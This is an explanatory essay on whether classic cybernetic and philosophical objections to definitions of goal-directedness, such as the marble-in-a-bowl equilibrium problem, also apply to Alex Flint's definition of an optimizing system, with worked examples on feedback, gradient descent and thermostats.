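# Which objections to cybernetic accounts of purpose also apply to modern definitions of optimization

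## The cybernetic accounts of purpose and the definition of an optimizing system

A falcon hunting a mouse, a kidney regulating the water in blood and a heat-seeking missile all seem to be goal-directed. Between 1943 and the 1970s, engineers, physiologists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by what a system observably does, without mentioning minds or intentions. Their definitions differ in detail but share the idea that a system has a goal if it reaches some state from many starting points and despite disturbances. These definitions are the cybernetic accounts of purpose, named after cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener did the most to found.

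Critics replied with counterexamples. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl seemed to fit the definitions, though few people would say that it has a goal. A cat that waits at an empty mousehole plainly has a goal but never reaches it. These cases matter again in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because many arguments about the dangers of AI depend on the notion of optimization. In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Flint proposed to define an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a wide set of states to a small one despite perturbations. This is nearly the same as the central idea of the cybernetic definitions, so a counterexample to them may also be a counterexample to Flint's.

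### Purposeful behaviour in 1943

The cybernetic accounts begin with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which set out to classify behaviour and to restore purpose as a scientific concept. Wiener and Bigelow had spent part of the war working on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one.

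The method is behaviouristic. An observer separates an object in thought from its surroundings and records its inputs (outside events that modify the object) and outputs (changes the object produces outside itself), ignoring its internal structure. Behaviour is any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so Rosenblueth and colleagues narrow it by a series of two-way divisions.

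Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output, and passive otherwise. A thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. It is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour may or may not be guided by feedback from the goal, and feedback-guided behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it without predicting anything. A cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path and runs to where it will be. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths, the target's and the stone's.

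On the cybernetic account, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is intrinsically purposeful, but not every machine is. People build roulette wheels to produce random results. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement has no final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works.

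The torpedo steers by its margin of error, the difference between its present course and the direction of the target. In a simple version, the torpedo measures the error at regular intervals and turns by a fixed multiple k of it, so that an error E becomes (1 − k)E at the next measurement. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. If the ship changes course, the torpedo begins to reduce the new error. This is negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal state controls the behaviour. With k = 2.5, the torpedo turns too far each time, so the error goes from 10 degrees to −15 and then to 22.5, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this kind of growing oscillation to that of a patient with disease of the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it carries a glass of water to the mouth.

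The definition is weak because it counts behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which leaves the observer to decide. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that their definition was "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. Their narrower term "teleological" is less vague, since they reserved it for behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

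Rosenblueth and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much feedback purpose needs. They classify a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the snake receives no signals from the frog once the strike has begun. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signals from the goal are necessary at some time. Both statements can be true only if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback, which is a much weaker requirement than continuous correction. The snake misses if the frog jumps after the strike has begun, whereas a torpedo that corrects its course continuously would turn and follow its target.

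Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, treats the 1943 account as a paradigm of what the thesis calls the artifact model, which holds that an analogy between organisms and machines is enough to characterize purposiveness. The older tradition, from Aristotle to Kant, distinguished the two. A knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism appears directed to its own growth and survival by its own activity. Nahas argues that the cyberneticians took over an ambiguity on this point from earlier behaviourist psychology. A torpedo, for example, is "intrinsically" purposeful in the 1943 sense because it uses the error to steer itself, even though the goal of sinking the ship came from a navy.

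### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) replaced the observer's interpretation with a relation among causes, which he called directive correlation. This relation holds between a response and its surroundings, with respect to some later outcome.

Let c be an earlier state of affairs that influences both the surroundings and the response. Write e(c) for the state of the environment that follows from c, and r(c) for the response that follows from c. Let F(e, r) be the condition that environment e and response r together bring about the outcome. The response is directively correlated with the environment if there is a range of alternative values of c such that:

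- e(c) and r(c) both change as c changes;
- F(e(c), r(c)) holds for every c in the range;
- F(e(c), r(c′)) fails when c and c′ are different values in the range.

Sommerhoff's example is a gun that tracks a moving target. Suppose, with made-up figures, that an aircraft flies in a straight line at 100 metres a second, that a shell takes 5 seconds to arrive, and that the shell destroys anything within 20 metres of its burst. Let c be the aircraft's position along its line when the gun's tracking device reads it, with values 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 2,000 metres. When the shell arrives, the aircraft will be at e(c) = c + 500, so a gun that tracks properly aims at r(c) = c + 500. The outcome condition F(e, r) is |e − r| ≤ 20.

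For a reading of 0, the aircraft and the shell both arrive at 500 metres; for a reading of 300, they both arrive at 800. The gun hits in every case. Mismatched pairs fail, because a shell aimed for a reading of 0 bursts at 500 metres while an aircraft first seen at 300 is already at 800. If the readings were only 10 metres apart, one aim would work for two neighbouring positions and the mismatched pair would succeed, so the range has to consist of cases that need different responses.

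The definition excludes two kinds of false positive. A gun fixed to point at the 500-metre mark destroys the aircraft when c happens to be 0, but its aim does not change with c, so its success is luck. A bomb that destroys everything within 10 kilometres succeeds whatever its aim, so it fails the requirement that mismatched pairs fail. Sommerhoff later used a chicken pecking at grain to show why a single success is poor evidence. A realistic dummy chicken could also hit a grain, and an observer who saw each peck once could not tell them apart without seeing them peck when the grain was in different places.

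Directive correlation does not require continuous feedback. The gun measures the aircraft's position once and fires, which satisfies the definition, as does the snake's strike. A torpedo satisfies it repeatedly, with a new c at each measurement. In this respect directive correlation is more general than the 1943 paper's account, and it avoids that paper's awkward treatment of fast movements that are not corrected once they are under way.

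The index to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's notebooks lists entries from 1958 to 1963 under the keyword *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*. Some of them put the relation into set theory, matrix form and algebra. The summary of one entry from 1961 reads "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation." Ashby apparently saw a path from one to the other, and critics would hold this closeness against the cybernetic accounts.

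### Plasticity and persistence

Most later critics attacked the version of the idea developed by the philosophers of science R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961), who described goal-directed behaviour by two features, plasticity and persistence. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines both. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, in ways that keep it on a causal path to the outcome. In the basic version of the theory, a system is goal-directed if and only if its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.

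A falcon flies to nearby prey from wherever it starts in a grassy field, and it adjusts its flight if the prey moves or an obstacle appears. The definitions also cover systems that maintain a condition instead of moving towards one. The human body, for example, keeps its temperature at about 37°C in quite different environments and compensates when the air suddenly turns colder or warmer.

Persistence is the more demanding notion because its definition is counterfactual. A disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate. A breeze too light to push the falcon off its line is therefore not a disturbance, and flying through it is not evidence of persistence. An observer has to know what would have happened without the compensation, which requires either an experiment or some knowledge of the mechanism. Nagel, like Sommerhoff, also required a certain independence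 between the response and the conditions that elicit it, to exclude cases such as a swinging pendulum.

The theory is meant to be reductive. Words such as "goal" and "end" do not occur in its definitions of plasticity and persistence, so if the theory succeeds, talk of goals is shorthand for a complicated kind of mechanical behaviour. Tugby also emphasizes that the theory concerns a system's present organization, not its history. Natural selection may explain why falcons hunt as they do, and engineers' intentions may explain why a missile works as it does, but on this view neither makes the behaviour goal-directed. A machine that came together by accident could also be goal-directed. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that a weapon could have an organization directed at killing innocent people, against its designer's wishes.

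### Flint's optimizing system

Flint started with a different question, what an optimization algorithm and an optimized nail factory have in common, and arrived at a similar definition. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds the value at which a function is lowest or highest. In engineering, optimizing a nail factory means getting more nails for the same cost.

An optimizing system tends to evolve towards one of a set of configurations, the target set, from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction. Both sets lie within the configuration space, the set of all states that a given description allows the system to have. The system still tends towards the same target set despite perturbations, which are changes imposed on its state while it is running. Flint words the definition in more than one way, and the versions are not exactly equivalent.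 One requires a physically closed system with a "small" target set and a "broad" basin, whereas the most formal one requires only that the basin be larger than the target set.

The simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It uses gradient descent to minimize the function y = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. The program starts with a guess, computes the slope of the function there, takes a step downhill, and repeats. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). With a first guess of 1.0 and a step of 0.05 times the slope, the next estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414.

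Suppose someone opens a debugger while the program is running and overwrites the current estimate with 2.0. The slope there is 16, the step is 0.8, and the next estimate is 1.2. From there the program runs through the same values as before and, given enough time, prints the same digits it would have printed without the interference. Very little software recovers like this. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using in the middle of a request will most likely make the server crash or send back a wrong answer.

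In this example, the basin of attraction is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the variable can hold. The function has a second minimum at −√2, and with the step size above, an overwrite of 3.0 sends the next estimate to −1.2, from which the program settles on the negative root. An overwrite of exactly 0 leaves the program stuck, because the slope there is zero. After an overwrite of 4.0, the estimates swing from side to side ever more widely, as the over-correcting torpedo does. The program behaves like the torpedo because it also uses negative feedback: near the target, the slope is positive on one side and negative on the other, so subtracting a fraction of it corrects the error, but subtracting too large a fraction over-corrects. These cases are consistent with the definition, since Flint holds that every basin has an outer edge. But a claim that a system is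 an optimizing system is incomplete unless it specifies how far the basin extends.

The definition covers people and organisms as well. Flint imagines a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If an intruder removes a wall at night, the crew replaces it the next day, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because if someone shifts one ball, they are likely to come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite does not qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

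Optimizing systems differ in their robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb perturbations, and how large those perturbations can be. A self-driving car may cope if someone moves it to another part of the road, yet fail if someone alters the memory that holds its critical code. Duality is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase but, in Flint's view, impossible for a tree growing to its full height, because the tree's DNA, which might look like the part in charge, is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell. Retargetability is whether a very small physical change can give the system a different target set while leaving its robustness intact. Changing a few memory registers will make the robot carry the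 vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. The tree falls in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

These are measures and not conditions. A system with no duality and no retargetability at all can still be an optimizing system.

Flint also addresses the problem that no closed system keeps moving towards its target for ever. A sealed chamber eventually runs out of power, and after a very long time everything in it decays into a uniform gas. One remedy is to assume an outside source of power. The other is to add a time limit, so that a system counts if it tends towards the target set up to some time T. Neither changes much in practice, since people already call a thermostat a heat regulator even though it will not work for ever.

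Flint acknowledges that mathematicians already had a concept very close to this one. A dynamical system is any system whose state changes over time as a function of that state. An attractor is a set of states that such a system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. The target set is an attractor, and "basin of attraction" is the mathematicians' term for the states that lead to it. If the attractor is a single state, like √2 in the program, it is a fixed point. If it is a loop of states that the system repeats, it is a limit cycle. Flint's example of a limit cycle is a satellite in orbit, which contradicts the verdict that a satellite is not an optimizing system. The verdict is right, and the satellite's orbit is not a limit cycle, because the satellite does not return to its old orbit after a push. A pendulum clock is a better example. After a small push, the escapement, the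 part that feeds energy to the pendulum, brings the swing back to its usual width.

The older, rival definition in the alignment literature comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 proposed measuring optimization by how improbable its result is. When an outcome ranks high in some agent's preferences, the optimization is more powerful the less likely it is that an outcome at least as good would arise spontaneously. Unlike this measure, Flint's definition needs no agent with preferences. It applies to a process rather than a finished outcome, and depends on whether the process recovers when something disturbs it.

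### The two families side by side

In the essay, Flint mostly compares the definition with recent writing on AI, but one reader said it reminded them of the 1950s, when people influenced by Wiener tried to define purposeful behaviour as robust convergence to a goal state. The two definitions are similar enough to compare clause by clause.

| Clause | Cybernetic accounts | Optimizing system |
|---|---|---|
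| What the observer studies | An object apart from its surroundings, or a response together with its surroundings | A whole closed system and its configuration space |
| Outcome | The goal, or the outcome condition F(e, r) | The target set |
| Range of starting points | Plasticity, or the range of values of c | The basin of attraction |
| Disturbances | Persistence, or correction by negative feedback | Perturbations |
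| How the system gets there | Negative feedback, a common earlier cause, or compensating changes | No requirement |
| Change of goal | No requirement | Retargetability, as a measure only |

Flint's definition can describe the cybernetic examples despite the difference in what the observer studies. In the 1943 account, the goal was a relation between the torpedo and something outside it. Flint's system would contain the torpedo, the ship and the sea, and the target set would be all configurations in which the torpedo touches the ship, wherever the ship is. The gun example fits as easily, with e and r as two coordinates of the configuration and F as a region in the plane they span.

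The row about how the system gets there matters more. All the cybernetic accounts set some condition on the means, while Flint's definition sets none. Sommerhoff's relation excludes the bomb that destroys everything within 10 kilometres, because the aim makes no difference to the result. Flint's definition does not require the aim to matter, and a system of bomb and aircraft does move from a great many starting configurations to the few kinds in which the aircraft is in pieces. So where critics found the older definitions too broad, Flint's is likely to be at least as broad, unless another part of it excludes the same cases.

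Plasticity and persistence are also less distinct in the newer definition. One commentator on Flint's essay objected that mentioning perturbations is redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin gives it a new starting state, and the definition already covers every starting state in the basin. The objection is sound as long as the configuration space includes whatever the push alters. If someone puts a wall in the falcon's way, for example, the case counts as a new starting state only if the configuration includes the wall. Nagel's persistence also required the system itself to make a compensating change, which has no equivalent in a definition that only specifies where states lead.

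An objection to the cybernetic accounts also applies to the newer definition if its counterexample can be described in that definition's terms and no clause excludes it. Each case therefore raises these two questions, and a third about the remedy. The clock example from 1943 can serve as a test.

The counterexample of a pendulum clock can be restated in terms of the definition of an optimizing system. The configuration space is the set of positions and speeds of the pendulum, and the target set is the loop of states in a normal swing. The basin contains the wider and narrower swings from which the escapement brings the pendulum back to that loop.

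Rosenblueth and colleagues refused to call a clock purposeful, but a clock with a source of power is an optimizing system under Flint's definition. Its target set is smaller than its basin of attraction, it recovers from small pushes, and Flint allows target sets that a system loops through.

It is unclear whether the definition can be repaired to exclude the clock without also excluding clear cases of goal-seeking. The 1943 requirement of a final condition would exclude the clock, but it would also exclude a night watchman who walks the same round until morning.

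## A marble in a bowl: systems that merely settle into equilibrium

Unlike the pendulum clock, a marble in a bowl has no mechanism that corrects its motion, yet it meets the same definitions. Its behaviour is plastic with respect to the outcome of lying at the bottom, because it rolls there from anywhere on the inside of the bowl. Its behaviour is also persistent, because it rolls back if a finger pushes it up the side. The push would have kept the marble away from the bottom if the force along the slope had not changed in response. That force is zero at the bottom, grows with the distance from it, and always points back towards it.

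In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), the philosopher Mark Bedau describes such cases in terms of deflecting forces, which move a system away from its supposed goal state, and restoring forces, which bring it back. The slope of the bowl supplies the marble's restoring force. Gravity is the restoring force for a pendulum that comes to rest after a gust of wind sets it swinging. Tugby traces the pendulum example to the philosopher Richard Taylor in 1950 and to Nagel.

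Some systems that tend towards a steady state do seem to have goals, so excluding all such systems would not solve the problem. A mammal's blood, for example, stays close to 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on the current concentration. The equilibrium problem is to find a condition that excludes marbles and pendulums but includes the regulation of water in the blood, the homing missile and the woodpecker looking for grubs.

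In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could exclude the marble because they did not count passive behaviour as purposeful, and the marble gets its energy from the finger that lifts it. But the same rule makes a soaring bird passive, and the definitions of plasticity and persistence include no such rule. By 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener were giving a magnetic compass as an example of a goal-directed system, and Tugby suspects they would have accepted the marble too.

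### One equation for a marble and a thermostat

A short calculation shows why no rewording of plasticity and persistence will help. Suppose that the bowl is full of thick oil, so that the marble creeps to the bottom without overshooting. Physicists call such a system overdamped. Let x be the marble's distance from the bottom and x′ the rate at which that distance changes. Near the bottom, the slope pulls the marble back with a force kx and the oil resists with a force cx′. The marble's inertia is too small to matter, so the two forces balance:

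cx′ = −kx, or x′ = −x/τ, where τ = c/k.

The distance therefore shrinks by the same proportion each second, following x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/τ). With τ = 2 seconds, a displacement of 10 cm falls to 3.7 cm after 2 seconds and to 1 mm after 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2, seconds.

Now take an idealized thermostat that varies its heating continuously instead of switching it on and off. The room has a heat capacity C and loses h watts for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. When the room is at the set temperature T*, the thermostat supplies just enough heat to make up the loss. It supplies K watts less for each degree above T* and K watts more for each degree below. Heating and losses together give

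CT′ = −(h + K)(T − T*), or T′ = −(T − T*)/τ, where τ = C/(h + K).

This is the marble's equation, with temperature error in place of distance. A small heated plate with τ = 2 seconds would go from an error of 10 degrees to 0.1 degree in 9.2 seconds, just as the marble goes from 10 cm to 0.1 cm. An ordinary room might have τ = 20 minutes and take 92 minutes, but its curve has the same shape. Someone who sees only the readings cannot tell which came from the thermostat, no matter how many pushes there are or how large they are.

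Steady disturbances do not distinguish the thermostat from the marble either. If the weather turns colder by d degrees while the thermostat's basic heating stays the same, the room settles hd/(h + K) degrees below T*. If someone presses on the marble with a constant force F, it settles at a distance F/k from the bottom. A better thermostat also adds up its past errors and keeps raising the heat until the room returns to exactly T*. The marble stays displaced as long as the force continues, but a damped pendulum in a steady wind comes to rest at an angle, so its speed returns to exactly zero. For small swings, the equation for that speed has the same form as the one for the temperature error under the better thermostat.

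An experiment on the parts would distinguish the thermostat from the marble. If someone disconnects the thermostat's temperature sensor, the heating no longer responds to the room, whereas the marble has no sensor to disconnect. The 1943 method ignored internal structure and so excluded such an experiment. In his repair, Nagel did consider the parts, or at least the variables that describe them.

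### The demand for independent variables

Nagel described a system by the states of its parts and by a goal state G. Suppose one part changes in a way that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organized" towards G if the other parts then change so that it returns to G, or at least moves towards it. To exclude systems like pendulums, Nagel added that the variables must be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

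He took this demand from Sommerhoff, whose definition of directive correlation shows why it is needed. The definition requires mismatched pairs to fail, as when a shell is aimed for one position and the aircraft is at another. In the marble's case, the environment is its displacement and the response is the force of the slope. A marble 10 cm to the left of the bottom, under the force that belongs to a marble 10 cm to the right, would move further away, so the mismatched pair fails as the definition requires. But this pair cannot occur, because in a given bowl the marble's position fixes the force. The marble therefore satisfies the definition, unless the definition also requires mismatched pairs to be physically possible.

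Nagel's independence condition also excludes the thermostat, because a working thermostat matches each room temperature with exactly one level of heating. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticized the condition in 1976. The same problem arises for any goal-directed system that works properly, since its restoring forces match the deflecting forces and so are not independent of them.

Nagel replied in 1977 with the example of the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. The faster the engine runs, the wider the arms spread, which closes the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because only the linkage connects the two, not a law of nature. Nagel therefore required the variables to be independent apart from the balance the system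 itself brings about. In the marble's case, he thought, the balance follows from the laws of motion alone.

Bedau answers that one can dismantle a bowl, just as one can dismantle a steam engine. If someone shatters the bowl or cuts off its sides, the marble's position no longer produces a matching restoring force. The match depended on the bowl's shape, which is part of the system's structure just as the linkage is part of the engine's.

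A defender of Nagel could require that the parts of a system survive being separated and that each can then still take any of its values. The engine and the governor meet this stricter condition, whereas breaking the bowl abolishes the restoring force. But a weight on a spring in a jar of oil meets it too. When the spring is unhooked from the weight, it can have any length wherever the weight is. When it is hooked up again, it draws the weight back to its resting place according to x′ = −x/τ. Few people would say that the weight has a goal, so the stricter condition does not solve the equilibrium problem either.

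### Six conditions and their counterexamples

Nagel never made it quite clear which variables have to be independent of which. Bedau considers six conditions, which cover the possible readings and some related ideas, and finds each too broad or too narrow.

| Condition | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature; a pendulum hanging from a balloon that rises and sinks with the air pressure | Each has a second independent variable and is still only a pendulum |
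| At least two independent restoring forces govern it | A steel pendulum bob above a magnet | Gravity and magnetism both bring the bob back |
| The independent restoring variables are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in blood | The condition excludes a clear case of goal-directedness |
| The deflecting variables are independent of the restoring variables | Goal-directed systems in working order | The condition excludes most clear cases |
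| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | A marble in a bowl that someone could shatter | The condition admits the marble |
| The causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables is not simple and direct | An elaborate arrangement of pendulums | The condition admits a pointless contraption |

The demand for two variables wrongly admits ordinary pendulums as well as odd ones. Almost any real pendulum meets it, unlike the idealized one in a physics textbook, because the air resistance or the length of the string varies a little for reasons that have nothing to do with gravity.

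Coordination seems a more promising criterion, but it is hard to see how any sense of "coordinated" that rests on a shared cause could include the kidneys and exclude the magnet. The kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water in the blood, and not to each other, even though it is natural to think of them as working together. Likewise, the forces that gravity and the magnet exert each depend only on where the bob is.

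The condition about indirect causes comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. It fits the standard examples well, since the causal path from a moving target to a missile's rudder is long, while the path from a marble's position to the force on it is short. As a counterexample, Bedau describes a steel bob that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, with the whole system coupled to a second pendulum. The system is in a gravity-free chamber, and a distant waterfall powers the electromagnet. The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions make the causes remote and complicated, but they don't give the bob any more of a goal than it had before.

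Bedau concludes that the difference between a marble and a woodpecker is qualitative, and proposes that the missing element is value, since the marble's rolling to the bottom does nobody any good. But his examples show only that a pendulum does not acquire a goal when someone adds variables, forces or causal steps to it at random. They do not rule out that some arrangement of parts could give it one. If someone added a camera, a motor and a circuit that steered the bob after a moving light, many people would say that it was following the light, even though these too are only additional parts.

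Requiring negative feedback is a repair of this more specific kind, and Tugby thinks it clearly excludes balls and pendulums. Whether it does depends on what counts as feedback. Taylor described a thermostat as something that "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature". The force on the marble likewise controls the marble's position and depends on it, and an engineer can draw the same loop for both systems. The loop alone therefore doesn't exclude the marble. The marble is excluded only if feedback also requires a detector, a separate part whose state varies with the quantity being controlled.

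Thirty years after Bedau, Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judged that no definition of this kind both rules out the marble and copes with the other standard objections. He also questioned the judgements against which Nagel and his contemporaries tested their definitions. They assumed they could recognize goal-directed processes when they saw them. But the growth of a tadpole into a frog, the regrowth of a salamander's limb and the return of a salmon to its native stream have quite different mechanisms, and people may group them together only because they all look like the work of someone with an aim. If Okasha is right about this, our impression that the marble has no purpose is a fact about human psychology, which a definition might reasonably disregard.

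### Accepting the marble

Flint disregards the equilibrium problem in *The ground of optimization*, the 2020 essay that introduced the concept of an optimizing system. One of his own examples is a ball in a valley, which is much like the marble in a bowl, and he calls it a weak optimizing system. The configuration space is that of the ball and the valley together, the basin of attraction contains every position in the valley, and the target set is the bottom. Nothing in the definition excludes this case, so the equilibrium problem applies to it too.

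Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stays behind it, but a sufficiently capable robot lifts it over. Flint regards the ball with the robot as the stronger optimizing system because it can recover from more kinds of interference. He sees a continuous range of cases between the two, and therefore no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that do not. The Dovetail research group, which works on the mathematical foundations of agency, reaches a similar position in *Defining optimization*. The group suggests that people hesitate to call simple attractors optimizers because they are interested in optimization that is unusual or impressive. Dovetail counts attractors as optimizers anyway and treats agents as the more interesting class.

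This response predates the modern definitions it is now used to defend. Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite and Nagel all held that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and Tugby asks why their followers did not simply call the marble goal-directed to a low degree. Nagel's reason was that the term would then apply to nearly every process, and so would "not be differentiating, and would therefore be superfluous". Bedau adds a second reason. A faulty thermostat that holds a room at 35 degrees is plastic and persistent with respect to 35 degrees, so that would have to be its goal. This is awkward for anyone who wants to say that the thermostat is failing to reach 20 degrees, but less so for Flint, who wants to predict where a system will go, in this case to 35 degrees.

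Flint's definition excludes his satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. It also excludes a frictionless pendulum, which Bedau lists among the equilibrium systems, because after a push the pendulum swings more widely from then on. In general, a system that loses no energy does not settle down, but few such systems exist at everyday scales.

Flint's other negative example, the billiard table, is also an optimizing system by the letter of his definition. He concludes that the balls have no target set because, if someone moves one while the others are rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement. But his own treatment of a tree allows a target set with many members, any of which will do, so the target set of the billiard balls can be all the arrangements in which every ball is at rest. With 16 balls, a full description takes 64 numbers, two for each ball's position and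 two for its velocity, and in the target set the 32 velocity numbers are zero. The balls move into this much smaller set from any ordinary state of motion, even if someone interferes, so Nagel's worry is well founded.

A broad definition of optimization could still be useful. Every object has a temperature, and the concept is useful because some objects are hotter than others. Flint and Dovetail need a measure on which a marble scores low and a builder or a missile scores high.

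Robustness, as Flint describes it, is not yet such a measure. One part of it is the size of the perturbations a system can absorb. Lifting a 5-gram marble out of a bowl 10 cm deep takes about 0.005 joules. Lifting a one-tonne boulder out of a valley 10 metres deep takes about 98,000 joules, or 20 million times as much, yet the boulder is no more purposeful than the marble. The other part is the number of dimensions along which the system can recover. Flint acknowledges that the robot is more robust than a rolling ball in some ways and less robust in others. It can carry the ball over a barrier, but one flipped bit in its memory may stop it altogether, while hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill. Nagel's version, in which a system is more directively organized if it can compensate for a more inclusive range of changes, has the same limitation. A falcon copes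 with obstacles that would stop a marble, but the marble still rolls to the bottom of its bowl at −100°C, which would kill the falcon. Neither system's range includes the other's, so Nagel's criterion doesn't rank either one higher.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) raises the old objection again, this time about agency. It argues that persistence and return to an attractor are too permissive to be a sufficient test of agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. Someone who accepts the marble as an optimizer and reserves the interesting questions for agents, as Dovetail does, still has to explain how an agent differs from a flame.

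### Retargetability

Of Flint's measures, retargetability looks best suited to distinguish the marble from the thermostat. Testing it requires an experiment that the curves above did not include. The experimenter looks for a very small change that makes the system go somewhere else, rather than displacing the system and watching it return. Turning a thermostat's dial from 20 to 22 degrees is such a change. No comparably small change makes a ball in an ordinary valley roll to a new place.

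A tiny physical change can redirect a marble that starts near a ridge between two hollows. Suppose the marble lies 0.1 mm to the right of the crest and is about to roll into the right-hand hollow. If someone moves it 0.2 mm to the left, it rolls into the left-hand hollow instead, which may be 20 cm from the other. On a loose reading of the definition, this makes the marble retargetable.

Whether it is retargetable on a strict reading depends on the description. If the target set contains both hollows, the push has not changed it, and has only changed which member the marble will reach. If the target set contains the right-hand hollow alone, the push has moved the marble out of one basin of attraction and into another. Either way, the surface is as it was before, and every other starting point leads where it always led. The thermostat's dial does something different. Write both systems in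 the form

x′ = −(x − g)/τ,

where g is a quantity that stays constant unless someone changes it. For the thermostat, x is the room temperature and g is T*, and a change in g redirects the room from every starting temperature at once. Near the ridge, someone has changed x and there is no adjustable g. So the repair excludes the marble on the ridge if the small change has to redirect the whole basin.

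A bowl does have a g, the position of its lowest point, which moves when someone tilts the bowl. In a very flat dish, 1 metre across and 1.25 mm deep, raising one edge by 1 mm moves the lowest point by 10 cm. But a sideways force of a thousandth of the marble's weight also moves its resting place by 10 cm. For a marble, easy retargeting and weak resistance to disturbance are the same property, because both come from a gentle slope. A thermostat avoids this trade-off, because increasing K makes it more resistant to the weather and leaves it just as responsive to the dial. Flint's requirement that robustness should survive the change therefore excludes the flat dish.

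The repair still fails as a sufficient condition. A wooden marble run could have a funnel that leads down to a hinged flap, with a cup on each side. A marble dropped anywhere in the funnel rolls past the flap into the left cup, even if someone jostles it in the funnel. A light touch on the flap sends every later marble to the right cup, from the same starting points and with the same resistance to jostling. The run therefore has a separate control and stays robust, and a lighter flap can make the control as sensitive as one likes. Yet the run seems no more goal-directed than the marble in the bowl.

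Making retargetability a necessary condition raises a different problem, because a strict condition would exclude the tree, which is only partly retargetable. Flint might accept this, since he classes the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. The cyberneticians' successors in biology would object, because growth towards a mature form is among their standard examples.

### Distance from equilibrium

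The cybernetician Francis Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. The attractor part of this definition is close to Flint's, because within the basin of attraction the system automatically compensates for perturbations. Heylighen uses this to explain plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and equifinality (reaching the same final state from many initial ones). Requiring the attractor to be far from equilibrium narrows the definition. "Equilibrium" here has its thermodynamic sense, which is narrower than Bedau's: the state a system ends up in when nothing supplies it with energy or matter. A system far from equilibrium keeps its state only as long as a supply continues.

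Heylighen's restriction separates the marble from the heated room, although the same equation describes both. The marble needs no power to stay at the bottom of the bowl. A room that loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside needs 1,500 watts of heating to stay at 20°C when it is 5°C outside. Similarly, the mammal needs food to regulate its blood, and the steam engine needs coal. In effect, the restriction brings back energy, which was part of the 1943 classification and which Braithwaite and Nagel dropped. The system must get energy from somewhere, but the object need not provide it.

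Restricting goal-directed systems to those that run on power excludes the marble but still includes some very simple systems. A table-tennis ball hovering in the upward stream of a hairdryer returns to its place after a gentle push, as the marble does in its bowl, and falls when someone switches the hairdryer off. The vortex over a bath drain lasts only while water flows into it, and a candle flame lasts only while it has wax and oxygen. The restriction would count the hovering ball as goal-directed, though it is hard to believe that the hairdryer has given it a goal.

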